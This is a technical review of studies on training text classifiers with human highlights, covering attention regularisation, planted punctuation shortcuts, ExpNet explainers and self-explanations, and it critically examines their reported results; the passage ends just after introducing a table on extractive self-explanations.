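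As a control, Herrewijnen and colleagues guided attention towards words that nobody had highlighted. For each training text, they randomly picked as many unhighlighted tokens as there were highlighted ones, or used all the unhighlighted tokens if people had highlighted most of the text. They used the four distances described earlier (squared error, absolute error, KL divergence and order loss) and a fifth loss, attention mass, which adds up the attention on tokens outside the target.

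They ran 20 trials to find the learning rate and λ with the best F1 score on held-out texts, then trained with three random seeds. To make λ comparable between losses, they first scaled each explanation loss to match the classification loss in an untrained model. For BERT's squared error on film reviews, the scaling factor was about 54 million, because attention weights and their targets are both tiny in a long text. Without this scaling, a λ of 1 would have had almost no effect.

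The table shows F1 scores for BERT trained on film reviews, averaged over the five losses.

| Training reviews | Film reviews: no penalty | Random words | Human rationales | Yelp: no penalty | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
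| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

With 500 reviews, human rationales raised the score on Yelp by 0.23 and random words raised it by 0.21. With all 1,472 reviews, there was almost no room for improvement. Individual results were erratic, especially with 100 reviews. On film reviews, human rationales gave 0.71 and random words 0.41 under squared error, but random words did better under the order loss, with 0.60 against 0.51.

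Some of the scores without a penalty are suspiciously low. An F1 score of 0.48 on two balanced classes is about what guessing would give, and with 500 reviews the standard deviation across the three runs was 0.16. Much of the gain probably came from preventing failed runs, which fits what Ferreira and colleagues saw. Tuning also contributed. For 100 SST sentences, the search gave unregularised BERT a learning rate at least 200 times lower than it gave any of the regularised versions, so that baseline had barely trained. The comparison between human and random words is more reliable, since the published settings list only one learning rate and one λ for both.

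DeBERTa had less to gain, because it already scored 0.91 on film reviews after training on 100 of them. Regularisation sometimes made it worse. With 100 reviews, the order loss stopped it from learning at all (0.34). With the full training set, guiding its attention lowered its score on consumer product reviews from 0.64 to between 0.35 and 0.54, whichever kind of word it was guided towards.

The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. The stance test set had only 21 comments, so each one accounts for about five percentage points of accuracy. The published table of BERT's in-domain results on hate speech is identical to the one for SST, presumably by mistake.

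### What SHAP showed

Herrewijnen and colleagues also used SHAP, which had played no part in training, to explain up to 100 test texts per dataset. The result was similar to the earlier one with DecompX. When BERT was trained on all the SST sentences with KL divergence and human rationales, the plausibility AUC of its attention rose from 49% to 83%, but the AUC of its SHAP attributions fell from 64% to 61%. The SHAP figure was also 61% when random words replaced the human rationales.

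DeBERTa on hate speech is an exception. With the full training set, its SHAP attributions had an AUC of 57% without a penalty and 68% to 75% with human rationales, depending on the loss. But training with random words instead of the rationales produced 65% to 74%, so learning to copy the highlights cannot explain most of the rise. Across all the experiments, SHAP agreed better with people when the classifier had a higher F1 score. A classifier that does the task well may rely more on the words that people would choose, however it was trained.

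### Does the penalty work by adding noise?

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits overfitting by adding noise to training. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training texts that do not carry over to new ones. This happens easily when there are few training texts, which would explain why the gains were largest in that case.

To test the idea, they shuffled the labels of the training texts, so the words contained no information about the label and a classifier could reduce its training loss only by memorising which text had which label. Without a penalty, BERT began memorising after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The models trained with a penalty did not converge, and their loss curves looked much the same whether the highlighted words were chosen by humans or at random.

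This is good evidence that the penalty hinders memorisation whatever the target words are. It is weaker evidence that noise is the cause, since any second loss that competes for the same parameters could slow memorisation. But a penalty that pushed attention to spread evenly over all tokens performed about as well as no penalty, which favours the noise explanation because adding a second loss was not enough by itself.

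The explanation also fits the results of Pruthi and colleagues. Their BERT students did not improve when attention regularisation used random highlights. Those students already did well without highlights, so there was little overfitting to prevent.

### Planting a shortcut in the punctuation

Ordinary reviews offer many clues to the label, so a classifier can do well without the highlighted words. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore made a dataset with a strong shortcut, similar to the earlier punctuation example. They took 500 film reviews and changed 25%, 50% or 75% of them. In the positive reviews they changed, they replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark. In the negative ones, they replaced every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark.

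The classifiers were tested on three sets of reviews: one with the same planted pattern, one with the pattern reversed, and one unmodified. The random target words never included exclamation or question marks, so they also drew attention away from the shortcut. This makes the control stricter, because any advantage of the human rationales then has to come from the words they draw attention to.

BERT learned the shortcut completely, scoring at least 0.99 on reviews with the planted pattern in every condition. On unmodified reviews, BERT without a penalty scored 0.89 when 25% of the training reviews contained the shortcut, 0.83 at 50% and 0.55 at 75%. The next table shows its scores with a penalty in the 75% condition.

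| Explanation loss | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| KL divergence | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Absolute error | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Attention mass | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Order loss | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Human rationales clearly beat random words for three of the five losses. The advantage was small for the attention mass loss, and there was none for the order loss. At 50%, the order loss gave 0.75 with human rationales and 0.85 with random words.

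The earlier results help explain the gap. With 75% of the 500 training reviews modified, only 125 were unmodified, too few for BERT to learn much about sentiment. It scored 0.57 after training on 100 ordinary reviews. In the other 375 reviews, the punctuation reveals the label, so BERT can predict it without learning much else. Highlighting the sentiment words pushes BERT to learn from those words too. With random words highlighted, BERT apparently learned almost nothing about sentiment from the 375 reviews, although under squared error the same penalty gave a score of 0.80 when all 500 reviews were ordinary.

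However, the shortcut did not go away. On reviews with reversed punctuation, BERT trained at 75% scored 0.00 without a penalty and 0.01 with squared error and human rationales, which means it followed the punctuation and got nearly every review wrong. At 25%, the scores were 0.07 without a penalty, 0.09 with random words and 0.27 with human rationales.

The formula from the punctuation example shows how a model can score 0.83 on unmodified reviews but 0.01 on reversed ones. Let s = a·g + b·p again, but now let p be +1 for an exclamation mark, −1 for a question mark and 0 for a full stop. Suppose training on highlights gives a = 1 and b = 3. A positive review with only full stops scores 1, which is correct, as it would be for any a above zero. With question marks it scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is wrong, and it will stay wrong until a exceeds b. After training on highlights, BERT used sentiment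 words when the punctuation was uninformative, but still followed the punctuation whenever the two conflicted.

A larger λ might shift that balance. Herrewijnen and colleagues varied λ with half of the training reviews modified. When the targets were human rationales, larger values improved the scores on reversed punctuation. But as in the original example, tuning λ on held-out texts with the same shortcut would not find those values.

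DeBERTa was less susceptible, with 0.88 on unmodified reviews at 75% and no penalty. Most versions with a penalty reached about 0.93 with either kind of word. On reversed punctuation, absolute error gave 0.37 with human rationales, 0.20 with random words and 0.05 without a penalty, while attention mass and KL divergence gave no advantage to human rationales. (For squared error, the published DeBERTa results are identical for human and random words in all nine comparisons, which looks like another copying error.)

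All these figures are averages over three seeds, so the smaller differences mean little. The published standard deviations do not help much, because in every row the values for unmodified reviews are identical to those for the planted pattern. The BERT result is still some evidence, since three different losses gave gaps of at least 0.20 in the same direction.

### A change that SHAP missed

The planted punctuation also shows that plausibility AUC can miss a change in what a classifier relies on. Training with squared error and human rationales raised BERT's score on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, so the classifier must have been using different evidence. Yet the AUC of its SHAP attributions rose only from 54% to 55%.

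This may have more to do with AUC than with SHAP. The film reviews averaged 489 tokens, of which people had highlighted 33 and left 456 unmarked. Suppose 20 of the unmarked tokens are punctuation marks, and training moves them from above all the highlighted tokens in the ranking to below them. The AUC rises by only 20/456, or 4.4 percentage points, even though the classifier has stopped relying on punctuation, its main shortcut. A flat AUC on long texts is therefore poor evidence that training didn't change what the classifier relies on. This objection applies less to the SST results of Ferreira and colleagues, because SST sentences average 22 tokens, nearly half of them highlighted.

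### Can sufficiency identify useful highlights?

If only some highlights help, it would be useful to identify them before training. Sufficiency is an obvious candidate for a test, since highlights that can replace the full text ought to be worth training on.

Kamp and colleagues tested this with BERT, its successor ModernBERT and two small GPT-type models on 14 versions of six datasets. An attention penalty raised the average F1 score in six to eight of the 14, depending on the model. BERT gained most at recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data, where its score rose from about 0.69 to 0.79. But sufficiency did not reliably predict the gains. The strongest correlation in the expected direction was −0.49, for BERT, and with only six datasets it was far from significant (p = 0.33).

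Individual texts showed the opposite pattern. Those whose highlights were least able to replace the full text were more often classified correctly. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the surrounding words more than the value of the highlights, and suggest calling it "contextual impact".

However, part of that pattern is arithmetic, because they computed sufficiency for the correct label instead of the predicted one. With two classes, sufficiency above 0.5 means the correct label's probability on the full text is also above 0.5, so the prediction must be right. Sufficiency below −0.5 means that probability is below 0.5, so the prediction must be wrong. They report these same two thresholds for BERT on arguments about new topics. The link between sufficiency and correct predictions is therefore weak evidence about which highlights are worth training on.

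They also asked whether it is better to train on every word that any annotator highlighted or only on words that all annotators highlighted. On HateXplain, the wider highlights raised ModernBERT's score by 22%, from 0.499 to about 0.61, and the narrower ones raised it by 14%, from 0.547 to about 0.62. The wider highlights have no clear advantage, because the final scores were similar and the two unregularised baselines differed even though they had the same texts and labels.

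### More labels or more highlights?

A team could spend the money for highlights on labelling more texts instead. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared these two options on a much larger scale than the other studies. It used 128,649 pathology reports from three American cancer registries, with 99,125 highlights by specialists. The classifier had to identify which of 69 body sites a cancer started in.

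They added each highlight to the training data as a separate short text with the same label as its report. They did not use the highlights to guide attention, because that had done worse in preliminary tests. They tested two versions of a transformer pretrained on medical text, one with an extra attention mechanism for phrases. F1 here counts all 69 sites equally, so it is sensitive to rare cancers.

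| Training data | Basic model: accuracy | F1 | Phrase model: accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| Plus 96,679 highlights | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| Plus 96,679 more reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

Using more reports gave better results than using more highlights on every measure, although the difference was small for the phrase model. Filtering the highlights by sufficiency did not reliably help. Dropping the worst 2,503 highlights raised the basic model's F1 from 0.571 to 0.586, but a stricter filter lowered the phrase model's F1 from 0.617 to 0.610. Adding only 100 to 1,000 highlights for each of ten common sites generally reduced overall performance.

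The highlights averaged 14 words in reports of nearly 600 words, and much of the useful information was outside them. A basic model trained only on the highlights reached 80.1% accuracy, while one trained on reports with the highlighted words deleted reached 88.1%, almost as high as with complete reports.

Metzner and colleagues recommend spending the annotation budget on new reports if the goal is accuracy, but their comparison favours new reports in two ways. First, the specialists wrote highlights when they disagreed with an automatic system's diagnosis, so the highlighted reports were unusual cases. The extra reports came from the general pool, as did most of the test reports, and may have helped partly because they were more typical. Second, the comparison matches the number of items instead of the hours of work. Joshi and colleagues found that labelling a new text took 1.3 times as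 long as highlighting one whose label was known. That ratio is too small to change the result for the basic model, which gained six times as much accuracy from reports as from highlights. However, it was measured with crowdworkers and short texts, so it may not hold for cancer specialists.

### When the content of the highlights matters

Joshi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about budgets, but they measured out-of-domain accuracy. Metzner and colleagues tested on reports from the same registries as the training data, where adding labels is the natural way to improve. If a shortcut appears throughout a data source, as in the original punctuation example, more labels from that source mostly repeat it, whereas highlights add information that the labels lack.

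The advantage of human rationales over random words grew in the same way. With squared error, it was 0.04 on unmodified reviews when a quarter of BERT's training reviews had planted punctuation, 0.06 when half did and 0.26 when three quarters did. When most of the labels could be predicted from sentiment alone, BERT learned to use the sentiment words without much help.

The gain that Joshi and colleagues measured may have come partly from regularisation, since the penalty had barely moved the attributions towards the highlights. If so, their annotation times make highlighting look like a better use of time than it is. A team with a few hundred labelled texts can check for this before hiring annotators by training with random target words, which takes only computing time. If the team already knows the shortcut, it may not need highlights. Replacing every exclamation mark and question mark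 with a full stop would have removed the planted pattern completely, which no penalty on BERT's attention did.

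## A learned explainer tested directly against attribution methods

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses human highlights to train a second, much smaller network that explains a classifier, rather than to change the classifier itself, as explanation regularisation does. This network, ExpNet, uses the classifier's attention weights to predict which words a person would mark as the reason for a label. Mihaila compared it with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and nine other attribution methods.

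### From attention weights to highlights

The classifier is a BERT model that has finished training on its task. Its classification head reads the top-layer vector of one special token. The top layer has 12 attention heads, and ExpNet takes two numbers from each head for every token in the text: the weight that the special token gives to this token, and the weight that this token gives to the special token. That makes a list of 24 numbers, fⱼ, for token j. ExpNet turns the list into a probability that the token belongs to the rationale:

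$$h_j = \text{ReLU}(W_1 f_j + b_1) \qquad \hat y_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_2 \cdot h_j + b_2)}}$$

The middle layer has 16 units, so the network has only 417 parameters. It scores one token at a time, and its input does not include which word the token is. It marks every token with a probability above 0.5, or the highest-scoring token if none exceeds 0.5.

Most tokens in a text are not part of the rationale, and a network can get most of them right without learning much. ExpNet's training therefore uses focal loss, which gives little weight to easy tokens:

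$$L = -\alpha_t (1 - p_t)^2 \ln p_t$$

Here pₜ is the probability ExpNet gave to the correct answer for the token, and αₜ adjusts the balance between rationale tokens and others. Leaving αₜ aside, a token with pₜ = 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 × 0.105 = 0.001, and one with pₜ = 0.3 has a loss of 0.49 × 1.204 = 0.59. The difficult token counts about 560 times as much as the easy one, compared with 11 times under the ordinary loss.

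### Training on two tasks and testing on a third

Mihaila used SST-2, HateXplain and CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The experiments left out the grammatical CoLA sentences and the HateXplain posts that were neither offensive nor hateful. Mihaila trained ExpNet only on the highlights for two tasks, then tested it on explaining a classifier for the third. Both training and testing used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

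People highlighted the HateXplain posts, but the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the training highlights for SST-2 and CoLA. The version of ExpNet tested on HateXplain therefore learned only from machine-made highlights.

Mihaila converted the attribution methods' scores into sets of words by taking the top 3 tokens on SST-2, 15 on CoLA and 9 on HateXplain, which are the average numbers of words that people highlighted in the training texts. F1 combines precision (the share of marked words that people had highlighted) with recall (the share of highlighted words that the method marked). The table gives F1 for ExpNet and the main baselines, with running times calculated from the published speeds.

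| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 | 0.07 |
| GAE (attention combined with gradients) | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 | 0.35 |
| GradCAM (gradients at the last hidden layer) | 0.234 | 0.356 | 0.396 | 0.35 |
| LRP | 0.339 | 0.355 | 0.372 | 0.35 |
| Top-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 | 0.05 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 | 0.07 |
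| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 | 5.1 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 | 8.3 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 | 0.9 |
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 | – |

ExpNet had the highest F1 on all three tasks, ahead of the best attribution method by 14% on SST-2, 31% on CoLA and 19% on HateXplain. It was also about 116 times as fast as LIME and 13 times as fast as SHAP. Only top-layer attention and rollout were faster. (The running times leave out the work of collecting highlights and training ExpNet.)

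### How many words each method marked

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of words a method marked for every word that people highlighted. This ratio differed between the methods, so they were not compared on equal terms.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| LIME | 0.7 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| SHAP | 0.7 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
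| Top-layer attention | 0.8 | 4.7 | 0.5 |

The top-15 rule marks every token of any sentence with 15 tokens or fewer. On CoLA, top-layer attention had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.21, so people had highlighted at most 21% of the words. Marking every word would therefore score at most 2 × 0.21/1.21 = 0.35. The twelve attribution methods all scored between 0.32 and 0.36. The cut-off removed nearly all the differences between their rankings, so the CoLA scores are almost useless for comparing the methods.

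On SST-2, the words ExpNet marked were correct less often than those LIME marked (a precision of 0.285 against 0.408). ExpNet still scored higher because it marked about three times as many words and found 66% of the highlighted ones, against LIME's 30%. Mihaila could have made the comparison fairer by using the same set of highlights to choose a probability threshold or number of words for each method.

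The random baseline raises another doubt because, as published, it beats all twelve attribution methods on CoLA. Its CoLA and HateXplain results look swapped, though, since random choices could not reach its CoLA precision of 0.388 if people highlighted at most 21% of the words. With the results swapped back, random words instead beat most of the attribution methods on HateXplain. Random precision is also an estimate of the share of words that people highlighted. Based on that estimate, marking every word would score about 0.41 on SST-2 and 0.56 on HateXplain, both higher than ExpNet's scores. The random results are too garbled to settle the matter, but the comparison should have included marking every word as a baseline.

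Plausibility AUC avoids the cut-off problem because it uses only the order of the scores. ExpNet's AUC was generally above 70%, so it learned something about which words people mark. But it came first only on SST-2, and some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two tasks. Mihaila also pooled the tokens of all texts before computing the AUC, which favours ExpNet because its probabilities are comparable across texts, while the scale of most attributions varies from text to text.

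The baselines may also have been set up badly. In the same month, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, tested a version of LIME that fills the gaps left by deleted words with fluent text from a language model. Ordinary LIME had an AUC of 25.5% on CoLA and 33.6% on HateXplain. Mihaila and colleagues blame the broken sentences that deletion produces, but noise from broken sentences should push the AUC towards 50%, not far below it. Reversing LIME's ranking on CoLA would give an AUC of about 74.5%, well above the new method's 59.8%. LIME may have scored so low because the software explained the wrong class.

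### Scoring an explainer against the answers it learned from

Even with perfect cut-offs, the comparison would favour ExpNet, because it is trained to mark what annotators mark and then tested on how often it does so. Nobody designed LIME or integrated gradients to predict annotators' choices. Testing on a new task makes the comparison harder for ExpNet, but annotators share habits across tasks, such as marking strongly worded phrases and skipping "the".

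For the classifier that relied on "subtitled", a faithful attribution method marks that word in "a wonderful subtitled drama" and gets an F1 of 0 against the human annotation. An explainer that has learned which words people tend to mark picks "wonderful" and gets an F1 of 1. Because a method can score lower for correctly identifying the classifier's reason, ExpNet's higher F1 is evidence only that its explanations are plausible.

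When a classifier is wrong, the words that people highlight for the correct label are unlikely to be the ones that caused the error. Leaving out misclassified texts hides this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels to test faithfulness because a method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and human labels reflect what people think the model should do.

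The test highlights may favour ExpNet as well. According to the main text of *Learning to Explain*, two people annotated the SST-2 and CoLA test sets independently, but according to the appendix, they checked Claude's highlights on part of those sets. If they started from Claude's highlights, ExpNet had an advantage because it was trained on Claude's highlights.

Feeding ExpNet attention weights from a BERT model never trained on the task would be an easy way to test how much it depends on the classifier it explains. If the F1 score stayed the same, ExpNet would be predicting what people find important in a text without using anything the classifier had learned. Kamp and colleagues give some reason to suspect that a model can predict highlighted tokens well without explaining the classifier well. Across six datasets, they found no correlation between how well a model learned to predict highlighted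 tokens and how well those tokens alone preserved a classifier's output.

### What ExpNet leaves untested

*Learning to Explain* does not test faithfulness. Mihaila argues that the usual tests are flawed because deleting words creates unfamiliar texts, a network can make up for a missing word through other pathways, and nobody knows the right answer, and that plausibility is therefore the more principled measure. The criticisms are reasonable, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since different tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary by task and model. But flaws in faithfulness tests do not make measuring plausibility a substitute for measuring faithfulness.

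ExpNet's design gives a reason for doubt, because half of its inputs cannot affect the predicted label. These inputs are the attention weights from ordinary tokens to the special token in the top layer. They affect only the ordinary tokens' final vectors, which the classification head doesn't use.

Mihaila also trained versions of ExpNet on each half of the inputs.

| Inputs | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
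|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from the special token to each word | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
| Weights from each word to the special token | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |
| Both | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

The best result on HateXplain came from the weights that cannot affect the label. Mihaila suggests that offensive words influence the classification directly through these weights, but that is impossible in the top layer. The weights may still be informative, because they depend on vectors from lower layers that do affect the label. More probably, they help predict highlights because offensive words behave distinctively in BERT, whether or not this classifier relied on those words.

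### A test with a planted word

The planted-token test of Bastings and colleagues could settle the question, because it supplies a classifier whose reason is known. For ExpNet it might go like this:

1. Train a BERT classifier on SST-2 with two planted tokens, one for each label, and check that it follows them.
2. Train ExpNet on the CoLA and HateXplain highlights, as before, so that it learns nothing about the planted tokens.
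3. Give it test sentences in which the token contradicts the sentiment, and count how often the token ranks first.

If the token for "negative" appears in "a wonderful drama", a person would highlight "wonderful" even though the classifier relies on the token, so the human explanation must differ from the classifier's actual reason. Bastings and colleagues also tested sentences of this kind, and the attribution methods performed much as they had in the main test. The ExpNet comparison omits L2 saliency, which would be the obvious baseline because it was the best method on BERT in that main test.

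It would also help to run ExpNet on the same sentences with a classifier trained without the planted tokens. A faithful explainer should give the planted token its top score only for the classifier trained with those tokens. If ExpNet marked "wonderful" for both, its highlights would reflect the sentence rather than the classifier. Passing this test would be evidence of faithfulness, but only for classifiers that rely on one decisive clue.

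### Asking judges in 2019

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, had already asked whether training on highlights produces explanations that people prefer. They compared two CNN classifiers on the 1,800 film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted. Both classifiers multiply each sentence's vector by a weight, add up the results, and classify the review from the total. One learned the weights from the review labels alone. The other also learned from the highlights, and weighted each sentence by the predicted probability that a person would highlight it.

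Crowdworkers saw two copies of each test review, one highlighting the three sentences weighted highest by a classifier trained on rationales and the other highlighting the top three from a classifier trained without them. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. For the 166 reviews that both classifiers labelled correctly, majority votes preferred the classifier trained on rationales for 43%, the other classifier for 20%, and neither for 36%. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The weights learned without rationales were still useful, since the sentences they ranked highest beat random sentences by 57% to 16%. The best accuracy over several runs was 90.0% with rationales and 88.5% without.

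Because these sentence weights are part of the classifier's calculation, they are more likely to be faithful than ExpNet's highlights. But the judges were asked only what supported the label, and they compared explanations of two different classifiers. Strout and colleagues noticed that, on the few reviews both classifiers got wrong, the one trained on rationales tended to highlight text that supported the wrong label, while the other more often highlighted text that supported the correct one. They wondered which of these a user would want. Someone looking for the cause of an error needs highlights that reflect what the classifier used, but the study did not measure whether either set did.

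### Measuring accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness together

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured all three. They changed the classifier without using any attribution method in training, so LIME and SHAP could both serve as non-guided checks. Their extra loss compares a text cut down to its rationale, r, with random selections of words from the same text:

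$$L_{\text{rat}} = -\ln \frac{e^{s(r)}}{e^{s(r)} + \sum_j e^{s(r_j)}}$$

Here s is the score of the correct class and each rⱼ is a random selection of words. There are usually two such selections. Suppose "extraordinarily horrendous" gives "negative" a score of 3, and the random selections "this is" and "film is" give it scores of 1 and 0. The fraction is 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7 + 1) = 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. Training lowers the loss by raising the rationale's score or reducing the scores of the random selections.

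The total loss is w₁L_cls + w₂L_rat, where the weights add up to 1. Resck and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to test about 30 pairs of weights and search for classifiers on the Pareto frontier, where no other classifier does better on one loss without doing worse on the other. To keep this manageable, they trained only the classification layer.

The table shows how the classifiers Resck and colleagues chose differed from ones trained on labels alone. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and the word-count model is a logistic regression. Plausibility is measured for LIME's explanations as the area under the precision-recall curve. Resck and colleagues reversed the sign of sufficiency, but in this table, as elsewhere, a decrease is an improvement.

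| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy (points) | Plausibility (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, HateXplain | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| Word counts, HateXplain | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | −0.28 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Word counts, film reviews | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| DistilBERT, tweets | +0.09 | +1.32 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

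DistilBERT's plausibility rose a little, with almost no loss of accuracy. The word-count model made a large gain in plausibility on HateXplain but lost more than nine points of accuracy. About half of the DistilBERT explanations on HateXplain already matched the highlights perfectly, and the rest improved by 3.3 points. The same classifier's accuracy on hateful tweets from another dataset rose by 0.47 points. However, Resck and colleagues chose the classifiers by looking at their results on the test data, so some of the smaller gains may be due to luck.

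The improvement in sufficiency is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears. The new loss trains the classifier on isolated rationales, so it handles inputs better when a deletion test leaves only a few words. Its confidence could therefore stay high even if LIME's explanations were no more faithful than before. Comprehensiveness, which the loss helps less directly, mostly stayed the same or fell slightly.

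*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects to pursuing plausibility in AI explanations, calling it an ethical issue. Resck and colleagues reply that they change how the classifier decides and never adjust the explainer to convince anyone. LIME or SHAP then explains the new classifier as it would any other. This defence does not apply to ExpNet, because its training changes only the explainer.

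## Models that state their own explanations

Attribution methods and ExpNet can only mark words in the text. A language model can also write a self-explanation, a sentence about why it chose a label. Researchers first trained models to do this by imitating reasons that people had written. Some now train models on measurements of the models themselves instead.

### Imitating written reasons

Much of this work uses e-SNLI (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which adds reasons written by crowdworkers to SNLI, an inference dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

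Workers saw the correct label, highlighted the essential words, and then had to write their own explanation using at least half of those words. Some just filled in a template, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]." Camburu and colleagues detected these automatically and had 11% of the explanations rewritten. In a sample of 1,000, they graded 9.6% as wrong. The rate was 19.6% when the second sentence followed from the first, because workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons.

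LSTM networks were trained in two designs. In one, predict-then-explain, the network predicts a label and generates an explanation that begins with that label. Training minimises a weighted sum of the label and explanation losses.

In explain-then-predict, one network writes an explanation from the two sentences, and a second network chooses the label from the explanation alone. This works because an explanation's wording usually reveals the label. A classifier given only the human explanations labelled 96.8% of the test pairs correctly.

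| Design | Label accuracy | Explanations graded as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0% | – |
| Predict, then explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Writing explanations after the label (predict-then-explain) did not reduce accuracy, but only about a third of the explanations were correct. Explaining first gave better explanations and slightly less accurate labels. Part of that difference arises because Camburu and colleagues chose the first design's settings for label accuracy and the second's for how well it predicted human explanations. They also graded only 100 test pairs by hand, and for predict-then-explain they counted only the 80 with a correct label.

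The explanations had to be graded by hand because the automatic score, BLEU, did not separate correct explanations from wrong ones. The predict-then-explain network scored 22.4 and human explanations compared with each other scored 22.5, even though two thirds of the network's explanations were wrong. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that papers using e-SNLI therefore compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

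Camburu and colleagues also argued that shortcuts help much less with writing explanations than with predicting labels. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right but fewer than 7 explanations. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because guessing gets a third of the labels right and almost no explanations. Even the predict-then-explain network, which saw both sentences, wrote only about 28 correct explanations for the same 100 pairs.

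### Why a correct reason may not be the real one

An explanation was "correct" in this grading if it justified the label, so the percentages measure plausibility. Nothing in predict-then-explain training connects the explanation to what actually led the network to predict the label.

Suppose the film-review classifier that relied on "subtitled" also learns to write the reasons people give. For "a wonderful subtitled drama", it can predict the label from "subtitled" while writing that the reviewer found the drama wonderful. This keeps both the label loss and the explanation loss low, but the explanation is false about how the classifier chose the label. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) makes the general point that a large network may learn to do both tasks well without sharing information between them.

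Explain-then-predict offers more protection, because the second network receives only the explanation. But the first network must select a label, at least implicitly, before it can generate an explanation for it, and it may use a shortcut to select that label. The selector in a select-then-predict model has the same weakness.

The design also works badly when the explanation makes sense only alongside the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues give the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A network that sees this explanation without the question has to solve a different problem. On one version of the dataset that contains this question, showing the question as well raised accuracy from 68.6%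 to 80.8%. On e-SNLI it added only one point, because workers were told to write explanations that made sense by themselves.

### Testing whether the label and the reason use the same input

Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore studied models that produce the label and the reason together, using T5, a transformer with 220 million parameters. They proposed two tests of whether the label and the reason are connected.

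The first test adds increasing amounts of noise and records when the labels and the explanations begin to get worse. If some level of noise ruined the labels but not the explanations, the two would probably depend on different information. The second test computes gradient attributions for the input tokens, once for the label and once for the written explanation, and compares them. T5 did well on both tests, for inference and for commonsense questions.

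Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this association as necessary for a faithful explanation, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose the word "subtitled" makes the film classifier choose "positive" and also makes it write the stock sentence "The reviewer praises the drama." Both outputs depend on the same word, so their attributions agree, and noise that obscures the word degrades both. The explanation passes both tests without mentioning subtitles, because neither test measures what the sentence means.

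Failing the gradient test is not conclusive either. A written explanation needs grammar and has to name the people and objects involved, so some of its attribution will go to words that don't affect the label. The test also has the weaknesses of gradients, such as saturation.

Another complication is that the noise test can penalize faithful explanations. It scores an explanation by how much seeing it improves another network's accuracy at predicting the correct label. When T5 chooses the wrong label, a faithful explanation should support that label and so mislead the other network. On e-SNLI, human explanations raised accuracy by 7.8 points and T5's lowered it by 0.9, but the human writers knew the correct labels.

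### Asking a language model which words mattered

Chat models can explain an answer on request, without special training. A free-text explanation is difficult to test by deletion, so Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked models to list words or passages from the input. The researchers could then compare the list with human rationales and mask the listed words.

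The latest version of the study covers four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. The models classified the sentiment of film-review sentences, with Danish and Italian translations, detected signs of forced labour in news articles, and judged whether statements from Wikipedia supported a claim about climate change. They explained only the answers they got right. The table gives the range over the four models.

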